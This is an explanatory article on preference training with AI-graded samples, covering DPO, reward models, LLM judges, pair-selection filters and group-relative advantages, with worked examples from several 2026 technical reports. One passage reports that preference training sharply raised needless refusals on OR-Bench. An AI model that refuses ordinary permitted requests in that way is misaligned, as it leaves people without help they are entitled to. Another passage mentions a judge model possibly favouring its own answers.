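# Preference training on a model's own graded samples: why the grader must rank well within each prompt

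## What is preference training on graded samples?

Preference training is a late stage in making a language model, after the model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. Developers take two answers to the same prompt, mark one as better, and adjust the model so that the better answer becomes more probable relative to the worse one. In a common variant, the model being trained writes the answers itself, and a grader, usually another AI model, decides which is better. Nobody has to write an ideal answer or rate anything by hand, but the training depends on the grader, because the model learns whatever order the grader puts the answers in.

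### One prompt, four answers

For example, a model might write four answers to the prompt "Why does ice float on water?" Answer A explains that water molecules freeze into an open lattice, so ice takes up about 9 percent more room than the water it came from and is less dense. Answer B says only that ice is less dense. Answer C fluently and confidently attributes the floating to trapped air bubbles. Answer D says that cold things float.

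The model being trained is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. For a prompt *x*, the policy π assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible answer *y*. The model builds an answer one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model picks each token at random according to these probabilities, so the same prompt yields different answers on different runs. The sampling temperature controls how much the answers differ. At temperature 1, the model uses its probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favor the most likely tokens, and near zero the answers are almost identical, which leaves the grader little to compare. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a report on Cantonese reasoning models, gives a temperature of 0.7 with four answers per prompt.

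Answers from the policy itself are *on-policy*, and answers from any other model are *off-policy*. In practice, the difference is a matter of degree, because developers often sample all the answers before training starts, and each training step then moves the policy a little further from the model that generated them.

The *grader* then scores the answers, say 9, 6, 4 and 2 out of 10. A *preference pair* is two answers to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected, such as A chosen and D rejected. Four answers make six possible pairs, and developers differ in which they keep. If the grader had scored C above B, perhaps because C reads better, training on that pair would have taught the policy to prefer a false explanation to a true one.

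### Reward models and LLM judges

Graders come in two main forms. One is the *reward model*, a language model whose usual last layer, which produces probabilities for the next token, is replaced with a layer that produces a single number. Developers train it on many comparisons between answers to give the preferred answer the higher number. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the reward model behind OpenAI's InstructGPT. It had 6 billion parameters, partly to save computation and partly because training a reward model with 175 billion could be unstable.

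An *LLM judge* is an ordinary chat model with written instructions for grading. It needs no separate training, and a developer can change the standard of quality by rewriting the instructions. In *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of language models from Japan, the instructions for most prompts tell the judge to give a whole number from 1 to 10 that reflects usefulness, relevance, correctness, depth, creativity and specificity. Some developers combine the two forms by having a judge label a large set of answers and then training a reward model on those labels.

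### From scores to preferences: the Bradley-Terry model

A score for one answer is not yet a preference between two. The usual bridge is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here r(x, A) is the score of answer A to prompt x, ≻ means "is preferred to", and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give A an even chance of being preferred, and a lead of 1 raises that to 73 percent, a lead of 2 to 88 percent, and a lead of 3 to 95 percent. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea.

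To train a reward model, developers start with a record of which answer won each comparison and adjust the model's scores to make that record as probable as possible under the formula. They do this by minimising −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), averaged over the pairs, where y_w is the winning answer and y_l the losing one.

A judge's marks out of ten are not on this scale. If they were, a 9 for A and a 2 for D would mean that A beats D more than 999 times in 1,000, which is not what the marks are meant to express.

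### The DPO loss

The older recipe for preference training has two steps after the comparisons are in. Developers fit a reward model, and then they use reinforcement learning to find a policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from the *reference model* π_ref, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Without the penalty, the policy can start producing text that the reward model no longer scores accurately, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

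Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The best policy for the objective above has a known form: it is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β). Solving that expression for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

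where π* is the best policy and Z(x) is a normalising constant that depends on the prompt alone, and so cancels when the formula compares two answers to the same prompt. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry model, and using the policy under training in place of π*, yields the DPO loss. It is easier to read with a symbol *h* for the log-ratio of an answer, which compares the answer's probability under the policy with its probability under the reference model:

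$$h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\Big[ \log \sigma\big( \beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,] \big) \Big]$$

Here π_θ is the policy, and θ is the weights that training changes. The chosen answer is y_w, the rejected answer is y_l, and 𝔼 is the average over all preference pairs. The log-ratio measures how much more or less probable an answer has become since training began. In the ice example, the loss falls when A's probability has gained more than D's, relative to where each started.

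At the first training step the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss gives A a 50% chance of being preferred to D. Training then raises the log-probability of A and lowers that of D. The push is stronger for pairs in which the worse sample still has the higher log-ratio. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

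The constant β sets how far a preference of a given strength should move the policy. Suppose that repeated comparisons would favour A over D 88 percent of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 2. The loss for that pair is lowest when the two log-ratios differ by 2/β. With β at 0.5, the difference is 4, and the odds of A against D grow by a factor of about 55 relative to the reference model. With β at 0.1, the difference is 20, and the factor is nearly half a billion. Factors this large are possible because an answer may run to hundreds of tokens, and small shifts in the probability of each token multiply. A larger β therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that DPO retains the KL penalty, which acts through the reference model inside each log-ratio.

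The loss has no term for truth or quality, so if the grader had ranked D above A, training would push the model just as hard in the opposite direction.

Reinforcement learning can use the same graded samples without forming pairs. It treats each score as a reward and raises the probability of answers that score well. *Best-of-n* samples *n* answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without further training of the policy. Ivison, Wang and colleagues used it with 16 answers per prompt to compare reward models in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*.

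### From human comparisons to AI comparisons

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the field's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Its modern form dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots rather than to produce language. Contractors watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, typically within 3 to 5 seconds. A reward model fitted to these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula then stood in for the contractors, who had to judge less than 1 percent of what the agent did. To allow for careless answers, the fit assumed that one response in ten was random, however obvious the right choice.

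Ouyang and colleagues applied the approach to GPT-3, using rankings from about 40 contractors. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine answers, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. People preferred the answers of the resulting model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used a model to grade answers for harmlessness and people to grade them for helpfulness. They called the method "RL from AI Feedback", or RLAIF. One model wrote two answers to a prompt designed to provoke harmful output. A second model, the feedback model, received both answers as a multiple-choice question, along with a written principle such as a request to pick the less harmful one. The probabilities it gave to the two options became the label. The team combined 182,831 of these harmlessness comparisons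 with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels for harm.

The original description of DPO, from May 2023, assumed that people would label the pairs. Five months later, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) released *UltraFeedback*, a public dataset labelled by GPT-4. GPT-4 scored four answers to each of 63,967 prompts on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the scores gave 340,025 pairs. The answers came from a pool of 17 models, so they are off-policy for any other model trained on the dataset. According to the RLHF Book, the online edition of Lambert's textbook, UltraFeedback set off the wide adoption of DPO.

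### Why developers use AI graders

The most obvious reason to use an AI grader is money. Ouyang and colleagues had to recruit contractors, screen them with a test, train them, write detailed instructions and answer their questions in a shared chat room. CantoneseLLM v2 was trained without human preference labels because its developers lacked the resources to collect them, so a commercial model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, graded the answers. An AI grader also makes it easier to change the training objective, which Bai and colleagues wanted to do without collecting new human labels each time. The option is fairly recent, since Lambert says in *Lecture 7* of his course on the subject that synthetic data became useful in this stage of training when GPT-4-class models arrived.

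Strong models grade more consistently than people, but they can be consistently wrong. The contractors who labelled data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another on 72.6 percent of comparisons, so a fair share of human labels depends on who did the labelling. A chapter summary by Manning, the publisher of Lambert's book, gives the rule of thumb that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. In training, random errors partly cancel over thousands of pairs, but a bias pushes every affected pair the same way, so more data does not remove it.

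Ivison and colleagues trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with DPO on each of 14 preference datasets and averaged the results of 11 benchmarks over six categories of skill. The model scored 56.8 before this training, 58.1 with the best human-labelled dataset, and 61.0 with the AI-labelled UltraFeedback, the best result. These datasets differ in their prompts and answers as well as their labels, so the gap is weak evidence about the graders alone. AlpacaFarm offers a closer match because it has one set of human preferences and one from GPT-4. The model scored 56.2 with the human set and 56.9 with the GPT-4 set, which was twice as large. These results suggest that AI labels were about as good as human ones for these purposes. Ivison and colleagues also found that the choice of which answer to mark as better mattered more than how good the answers were, so the method depends heavily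 on the grader.

Nobody seems to have counted how many developers now work this way, and a count would miss those who don't publish their methods, but examples are easy to find. AI-graded pairs are used in specialised research as well as in the Japanese and Cantonese models, both from autumn 2026. *FinTrace* (2026), on AI agents that carry out long financial tasks, uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to compare each agent's run with a reference run. In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), models learn to describe behaviours they picked up in training, and a judge scores each description from 1 to 10 on how closely it matches the true one. DPO has also spread beyond chat. *Thomson* (2026), for example, applies it to single decisions within long research tasks, such as whether to search before answering. According to the RLHF Book, however, the largest laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive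 advantage, even though academic studies find that synthetic preferences perform comparably.

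## How are several answers to one prompt turned into preference pairs?

Developers choose a set of prompts, sample several answers to each, grade the answers, pick pairs, filter out the pairs they distrust, and train on the rest. The DPO loss accepts any pair of answers to the same prompt, so how developers pick and filter pairs determines which of the grader's judgements the policy is trained on.

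### Choosing pairs from four scores

A prompt with *k* answers has k(k−1)/2 possible pairs, so twelve answers make 66. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) describes two common ways to collect human preferences, labeling one pair per prompt or labeling all of them. If a grader instead scores each answer separately, twelve scores put all 66 pairs in order, so using more pairs takes more training time but no more grading.

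Suppose the grader scores four answers, E, F, G and H, as 8, 7, 7 and 3. F and G tie, so only five of the six pairs have a winner.

| Rule | Pairs (chosen > rejected) |
|---|---|
| Highest against lowest | E > H |
| All ordered pairs | E > F, E > G, E > H, F > H, G > H |
| Minimum margin of 2 | E > H, F > H, G > H |
| Top two against bottom two | E > G, E > H, F > H |
| Highest against a random other | one of E > F, E > G, E > H |

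Highest against lowest keeps the pair that the grader is least likely to have backwards, and ignores F and G.

Taking all ordered pairs uses every distinction the grader made, but in two of the five pairs the scores differ by only one point. The basic DPO loss uses only the labels "chosen" and "rejected", not the scores, so it treats a one-point lead the same as a five-point lead. H is also the rejected answer in three of the pairs, so an error in H's score affects all three. A prompt with four distinct scores contributes six pairs, so it gets more weight in training than a prompt with many ties.

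A minimum margin of 2 removes the two one-point pairs. H is the rejected answer in all three remaining pairs, so they train the policy to avoid H but not to prefer E to F. Raising the minimum to 5 leaves only the pair of E and H.

The last two rows of the table are compromises. *OffSeeker* (2026), on AI agents that do research, pairs each of the two best attempts at a task with each of the two worst and keeps a pair only if the chosen score is strictly higher. Here one of those pairs would be F and G, which the rule would drop because their scores are tied. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, test a rule that pairs the best of four answers with one of the other three at random, which they trace to the UltraFeedback dataset. On these scores the average margin would be 2.3 points, but two times out of three it would be only one point.

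### LLM-jp-4: four answers from the model itself

In *LLM-jp-4*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) pair the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with the lowest-scoring one. All the answers come from the model they are about to train, so each of their two models needs its own dataset. One model has 8.6 billion parameters, and the other has 32.1 billion, of which 3.8 billion are active for each token. Both write out their reasoning before the final answer, at low, medium or high effort.

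Most of the prompts are a random sample of those used in supervised fine-tuning, the previous training stage, in which the model imitates example answers. The team added one new source, a set of safety prompts. The model writes four answers to each prompt at temperature 1.0. A top-p setting of 0.95 limits sampling at each step to the most likely tokens that together hold 95 percent of the probability, which cuts off most garbled continuations while still letting the answers differ.

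The judge is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The team builds training data only with models under open-source licences, which rules out Claude, Llama and OpenAI's proprietary models. The judge uses the ten-point scale described earlier, except on the safety prompts, where it rates safety as a whole number from 1 to 5. It is instructed to grade mainly on the final answer and not to lower the score because the reasoning was long or short.

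Ties are common when scores are whole numbers. If several answers share the top score, the team picks one of them at random as the chosen answer. If several share the bottom score, it picks two of them as rejected answers, so the prompt yields two pairs. With scores of 8, 3, 3 and 3, the team would pair the 8 with two of the 3s.

The team then keeps a prompt only if its top score is above 6 and the gap between its top and bottom scores is at least 2. (For safety prompts, the top score must be above 3 and the gap at least 1.) The team also drops a pair if one final answer has more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. In the worked example, E and H easily pass the two score filters. But the length filter runs after the pair is chosen, so if E and H differ too much in length, the prompt contributes no pair, even though F and H might have passed all three filters.

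This leaves 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger. Each model trains on its pairs twice, with β set to 0.5.

### What each filter throws away

Liu and colleagues say the length filter is meant to reduce length bias. They don't say why they use the other two, but the reasons are easy to guess.

The minimum gap guards against pairs whose order is close to a coin toss. If the judge could as easily have given 7 as 8, a one-point lead means little. The price is that every prompt with four similar scores disappears, whether the answers were all good or all bad. To see how many prompts that might be, take a maths problem that the policy solves with probability *p*, and assume that the judge gives one score to every right answer and a much lower one to every wrong answer. The chance that *k* samples include at least one of each is

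$$1 - p^k - (1-p)^k$$

With four samples, the chance of getting both a correct and an incorrect answer is 88 percent when the policy solves the problem half the time, 34 percent when it succeeds nine times in ten, and 4 percent when it succeeds 99 times in 100. The chance is also 34 percent for a problem that the policy solves only one time in ten. The prompts that yield pairs are therefore mostly those of medium difficulty for this policy. Drawing more samples weakens this effect, and with twelve the 34 percent chance rises to 72 percent.

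The minimum top score prevents training on pairs in which the chosen answer is merely the least bad. A prompt whose answers score 6, 5, 2 and 1 is dropped, even though the gap is the same as in the worked example. The filter removes difficult prompts most often, and these are arguably where the policy has the most to learn. It may help if the policy learns mainly by imitating the chosen answer, since a 6 is a poor answer to imitate. But Melikidze and colleagues build on the "delta learning hypothesis", which holds that the difference between two answers matters more than the quality of either. If that is right, the filter discards useful pairs, such as a 6 against a 1.

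The length ratio limit removes pairs whose answers differ too much in length, to stop the policy from learning that longer is better. But a thorough answer is often paired with a short, lazy one, so the limit also removes useful pairs. In the ice example from the previous section, an explanation of the crystal lattice paired with "cold things float" would far exceed the limit, although the grader had ranked the two correctly. The limit also removes pairs in which a concise answer beat a rambling one, which would have taught the policy to be brief.

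The counts that Liu and colleagues publish for each source give some idea of the losses. For the smaller model, one set of mathematics prompts yielded 5,000 pairs at both low and medium effort, which looks like a cap, but only 874 at high effort. A set of Japanese school mathematics problems yielded 2,251 pairs at low effort, 1,200 at medium and 478 at high. Plausibly, with more reasoning, all four answers are more often correct and score the same. Consistent with this, the larger model produced fewer pairs from the school problems at every level of effort (1,328, 750 and 324). The team also removed sequences of more than 64,000 tokens, which may also have reduced the counts at high effort, where reasoning is long.

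### Apertus 1.5: a pool of 24 models, then the model itself

Apertus is a family of open models from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of preference training for the versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Only the larger model gets *offline* training, which uses a fixed dataset of answers by other models. Both get *online* training, which uses answers that the model itself writes during training.

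For the offline dataset, the team took the prompts from Dolci-Instruct-DPO, a public preference collection, and discarded its answers and labels. The prompts cover code, mathematics, science, chat, safety and precise instruction following. Twenty-four models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 675 billion parameters, each answered every prompt once at temperature 1.0, producing about 6.2 million answers.

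The judge, Qwen3-235B, rated each answer for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction-following on a scale from 1 to 5. Each aspect took a separate request, so the whole job needed about 25 million. The judge had to reply with a single token, a digit from 1 to 5, but the team did not use the digit itself. It took the probability p_k that the judge assigned to each digit *k* and computed the expected value:

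$$s = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\, p_k$$

A judge that puts 70 percent probability on 4 and 30 percent on 5 thus gives a score of 4.3, whereas using only the most likely digit would give 4. The final score is the mean over the four aspects. Exact ties are much rarer with fractional scores than with whole numbers, and no prompt had all 24 answers tied.

Each prompt then yields one pair, the highest-graded answer against the lowest. Xu and colleagues call this rule MaxMin. Melikidze and colleagues found that, after DPO, MaxMin beat random pairs by a wide margin but did worse than three other rules. Xu and colleagues justify MaxMin partly by saying it was the strongest rule in that comparison, which overstates the result.

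The Apertus team set no minimum score or gap. It removed prompts that overlapped with its benchmarks or exceeded 3,600 tokens, and kept 94.6 percent of the original 259,922. Two sources of prompts with precise formatting instructions lost between 12 and 19 percent, while most others lost at most 5 percent.

Requiring a minimum score gap would have removed almost no pairs. The chosen answers average 4.90 and the rejected ones 1.13, and in 97.9 percent of pairs the two scores are at least two points apart on a scale four points wide. The gaps are this large because the pool mixes small and large models. Three small models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, supply 73 percent of the rejected answers, and four large ones supply 59 percent of the chosen answers. One of the four large models is also the judge, and its own answers make up 21.6 percent of the chosen ones. The team says it cannot rule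 out self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own writing.

Training on these pairs uses a version of DPO that divides β by the length of the answer in tokens. This is why β is set to 25, much higher than the 0.5 of LLM-jp-4, but the effective β for a 250-token answer is only 0.1.

The online stage has no fixed dataset. The policy answers a batch of prompts, the judge scores the answers, and the policy trains on the resulting pairs before it answers the next batch. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of pair selection in online DPO, points out that this keeps the training pairs closer to on-policy. The smaller Apertus generates twelve answers per prompt and the larger one eight, to reduce compute. Both sample at temperature 1.0, and each pair again sets the highest-scoring answer against the lowest. One pass covers 242,688 prompts, so the smaller model generates about 2.9 million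 answers.

All of these must be scored before training can continue. Qwen3-235B occupies four computing nodes, so the team replaced it with Qwen3.6-27B, which fits on one, and scored only helpfulness instead of all four aspects. The team tested both changes. Judging by helpfulness alone, the smaller judge picked the better answer at least as often as the larger one on three benchmarks of labelled answers (84.0 against 77.5 percent on JudgeBench, 76.5 against 76.1 on RewardBench 2, and 83.3 against 79.3 on RM-Bench).

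The team tested whether one aspect could stand in for four on a separate set of about 60,000 prompts. After they removed the effects of prompt difficulty and the answering model's strength, the correlations between aspects ranged from 0.64 to 0.75. Xu and colleagues call the simplification safe. That seems generous for helpfulness and truthfulness, because a correlation of 0.64 means the two could still order many answers differently. Benchmark accuracy is better support, since all four aspects scored within a few points of one another. However, both checks test only the judge, not a policy trained on its scores.

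### One model's answers or many models' answers

A pool provides wide gaps between chosen and rejected answers, the chosen answers may be better than anything the policy can write, and developers can generate the answers once and reuse them for any number of models. But the rejected answers are other models' mistakes. Making a clumsy answer from a 1.7-billion-parameter model less probable does little for a policy that would never have written it. When the policy generates both answers, the loss adjusts the relative probability of answers that the policy actually produces.

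Xu and colleagues compared the two approaches from the same starting points. On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 80.2 percent before preference training, 80.0 after offline training on the pool's answers, and 86.1 after online training on its own answers. The difference was smaller across a wider set of benchmarks, where an intermediate version of the model rose from an average of 51.4 to 54.0 with offline training, 54.6 with online training, and 55.5 with a mixture of both. The mixture lost its advantage on the final versions, and the released model uses online training alone.

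Offline training instead helped the larger model more, raising its score from 54.0 to 56.1, compared with 55.5 for online training. Answer length explained much of the difference. Reinforcement learning had left this model giving short answers, averaging 253 tokens. Offline training lengthened them to 501 tokens, while online training shortened them to 231. A model that learns from its own samples can only choose among the kinds of answers it already gives, and this one gave few long ones. But online training cut the share of degenerate outputs, such as endless repetition, from 10.6 percent to 2.2 percent, while offline training left it unchanged. The team settled on offline training followed by online training.

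Online training was also sensitive to the learning rate and β. The values that worked best for the smaller model shortened an earlier 70-billion-parameter Apertus's answers from 280 tokens to 160 and lowered its coding score from 60.5 to 44.3. A lower learning rate with a larger β avoided the damage.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the answers' source, because the offline and online runs also differ in the judge, the number of aspects, β and the treatment of length. In one early set of runs, a software fault caused the "online" answers to come from the model as it stood at the start of training, not from the current policy. Those runs still gained 4.4 points, compared with 3.7 for offline training from the same checkpoint, so some of the benefit may come from using the model's own answers, even without constantly refreshing them.

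*CroCo* (2026), on preference training across languages, offers a cleaner test. It trains EuroLLM-9B on pairs of its own answers, then repeats the pipeline with answers from aya-3B, keeping everything else fixed. With its own answers, EuroLLM-9B came out ahead in 10 of 14 settings. With aya-3B's answers, the gains were at most 1.7 points and often zero or slightly negative. Because aya-3B is smaller, weaker answers might explain some of the difference, although *CroCo* attributes it to the source of the answers and reports the same effect whichever model supplied them. One borrowed model is also very different from a pool of 24 with very wide gaps, and the larger Apertus did gain from such a pool. This evidence suggests that a model's own answers are the better default, and that a pool is most useful when the model needs something its own samples can't provide, such as length.

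Both Apertus models' average scores rose over this stage, from 49.3 to 54.8 for the smaller model and from 55.3 to 61.2 for the larger. Refusals also rose on the hard part of OR-Bench, a test for needless refusals, from 7.6 to 79.0 percent of prompts for the smaller model and from 24.7 to 67.6 percent for the larger. Some of those prompts do deserve a refusal, but too few for a jump this large to be harmless. The pool cannot have caused the increase in the smaller model, which trained only on its own answers.

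A policy's own answers are also harder to grade. A judge can usually distinguish an answer by a model with hundreds of billions of parameters from one by a model with 1.7 billion. But four samples from one policy may differ only by a single wrong step or invented fact, and the judge must notice it to mark the better answer as preferred.

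## Why does only the order within a prompt reach the model?

A grader's score reflects both how well answers to a prompt tend to do and how one answer compares with the others to that prompt. Preference training uses only the comparison. The general level of a prompt's scores cancels out in DPO, best-of-n and the common forms of reinforcement learning, and it matters only when developers compare scores from different prompts.

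### Splitting a score into two parts

Write the score of answer *y* to prompt *x* as

$$r(x,y) = a(x) + e(x,y)$$

where a(x) is the average score for the policy's answers to that prompt, and e(x,y) is how far this answer lies above or below the average. In the earlier example, the answers E, F, G and H scored 8, 7, 7 and 3. Their average is 6.25, so the answer-level parts are 1.75, 0.75, 0.75 and −3.25. The average may be high because the question is easy, because the policy knows the subject well, or because the grader is lenient on that kind of prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, splits scores in the same way to study best-of-n. He treats training as a likely further application, which he did not test.

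In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that A beats B depends on the difference between their scores:

$$\begin{aligned} r(x,A) - r(x,B) &= [a(x) + e(x,A)] - [a(x) + e(x,B)] \\ &= e(x,A) - e(x,B) \end{aligned}$$

The prompt-level part of the reward, a(x), drops out. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, because both imply the same preferences. Developers fit reward models to comparisons between answers to the same prompt, which leave a(x) undetermined. A reward model's scores still include some value of a(x) for every prompt, so a score of 5 on one prompt and 3 on another is poor evidence that the first answer is better.

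Equivalent reward functions also lead to the same best policy in the older recipe, which maximises reward with a KL penalty. That policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{[a(x)+e(x,y)]/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{[a(x)+e(x,y')]/\beta}}$$

The factor e^{a(x)/β} appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. Best-of-n is simpler still, since adding the same number to all the scores leaves the same answer on top:

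$$\arg\max_y\, [a(x) + e(x,y)] = \arg\max_y\, e(x,y)$$

### Reinforcement learning subtracts the group average

REINFORCE, the simplest reinforcement learning method for this purpose, samples an answer and changes its log-probability in proportion to its score. With one sample and only positive scores, a bad answer to an easy prompt gets a strong push upwards. Over many samples the effect of a(x) averages out, because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1:

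$$\mathbb{E}_y\big[a(x)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = a(x) \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = a(x)\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

In a real training run with few samples, though, a(x) adds noise. The usual remedy is to subtract a *baseline*, a number that does not depend on the answer in question. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, recommend REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which samples *k* answers to a prompt and compares each with the average of the others. The result, called the *advantage*, sets the direction and size of the push:

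$$\begin{aligned} A_i &= r_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j \\ &= [a(x) + e_i] - \Big[a(x) + \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} e_j\Big] \\ &= e_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} e_j \end{aligned}$$

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

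Adding a constant to every score shifts the mean by the same amount and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so a(x) cancels here too. *DeepSeekMath* points out that this relative scoring suits reward models, which developers train on comparisons between answers to the same question. Lambert likewise describes the advantage as depending entirely on an answer's value relative to its peers.

The table shows what happens to the four answers when every score rises by 5 (ignoring the ceiling of ten), and when E and H swap scores.

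| Scores of E, F, G, H | Best-of-4 choice | Highest against lowest | RLOO advantages | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 7, 7, 3 | E | E > H | 2.33, 1, 1, −4.33 | 0.91, 0.39, 0.39, −1.69 |
| 13, 12, 12, 8 | E | E > H | 2.33, 1, 1, −4.33 | 0.91, 0.39, 0.39, −1.69 |
| 3, 7, 7, 8 | H | H > E | −4.33, 1, 1, 2.33 | −1.69, 0.39, 0.39, 0.91 |

The five extra points change nothing. The swap leaves the prompt's average at 6.25, but training now favours the worst answer over the best.

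Only DPO and best-of-n depend on order alone. Reinforcement learning also uses the distances between scores. If H had scored 6 instead of 3, the order would be the same, but E's RLOO advantage would fall from 2.33 to 1.33. Its GRPO advantage would rise from 0.91 to 1.41, because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges differences when the scores are close together. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the spread of scores also affects how fast reinforcement learning makes progress.

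### DPO takes one bit from each pair

The gradient of the DPO loss shows exactly where the grader's judgement enters. With *h* again standing for the log-ratio of an answer, it is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\, \sigma\big(\beta[h(y_l) - h(y_w)]\big)\, \big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

Training moves against this gradient, so the difference on the right pushes the policy towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. The σ term is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends only on the policy and the reference model. The grader's scores don't appear in the gradient, so once developers have fixed the pair, the grader only determines which of the two answers is *y_w*.

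Reversing a pair's label reverses the direction of its update. At the first training step, the weight is one half under either label, so the two updates are exact opposites. Later, their sizes differ. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has already moved the log-ratios 20 apart in E's favour. The pair E > H has a weight of 0.12, because the policy has largely learned it. With the label reversed, the pair would have a weight of 0.88. A wrong label therefore gets the most weight when it contradicts something the policy has already learned from other pairs.

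### Where absolute scores come back

All these cancellations happen within one prompt. If a step compares scores from different prompts, or compares them with a fixed number, a(x) no longer cancels, and any tendency of the grader to be lenient on some kinds of prompt and strict on others affects the result.

Cut-offs are the most common case. Suppose that half the prompts are easy for the policy, with an average score of 8, and half are hard, with an average of 5. On both kinds, individual scores follow a bell curve around the average with a standard deviation of 1, and the grader orders the answers equally well. Developers sample four answers to each prompt and keep the prompt only if the best scores above 6, the same minimum top score as in the previous section. Practically every easy prompt passes. A hard prompt passes only if at least one answer lies a full standard deviation above the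 average, and the chance of that is

$$1 - 0.841^4 \approx 0.50$$

Two-thirds of the surviving prompts are therefore easy. If the grader becomes one point stricter on the hard prompts without changing the order of any answers, the chance that a hard prompt passes drops to 9 percent, and easy prompts make up 92 percent of the survivors. Without the cut-off, the stricter grading would not change the pairs. *CantoneseLLM v2* has a narrower cut-off, under which an answer can't be the chosen one if it has no reasoning block and scores below 3 overall.

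The imbalance is worse when developers skip the pairs and fine-tune on every answer above a threshold. With the original scores in the example, 98 percent of answers to easy prompts score above 6, compared with 16 percent of answers to hard ones, so 86 percent of the training examples come from easy prompts. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which *DeepSeekMath* compares with GRPO, keeps the correct answers and reinforces them all equally. A problem the policy solves nine times in ten therefore supplies nine times as many examples as one it solves one time in ten. When *DeepSeekMath* tested both methods online with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, GRPO did better on two benchmarks, but it also penalises wrong answers, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the imbalance. Reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT), which Ahmadian and colleagues test, avoids the imbalance by training on the best of *k*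 answers to each prompt, which restores the comparison within the prompt.

Filtering out prompts by their average score is harmless when all the answers to each removed prompt are tied, because tied answers give no relative signal. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO that keeps a group of answers only if at least one is correct and at least one is incorrect. With marks of 1 and 0, this removes the prompts whose average is exactly 0 or 1, where all the answers are tied. But dropping every prompt that averages below 5 out of 10 can discard useful signal, because a hard prompt may have a low average and still have answers in a clear order.

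The prompt can also affect margins, though less obviously. A margin is the difference between two scores for one prompt, so a(x) cancels, but a prompt can also stretch or compress the grader's scale. If good answers to easy questions all score 9 or 10, the same difference in quality may show up as one point there and three points in the middle of the scale. Keeping only the pairs with the largest margins would then favour prompts whose answers score in the middle.

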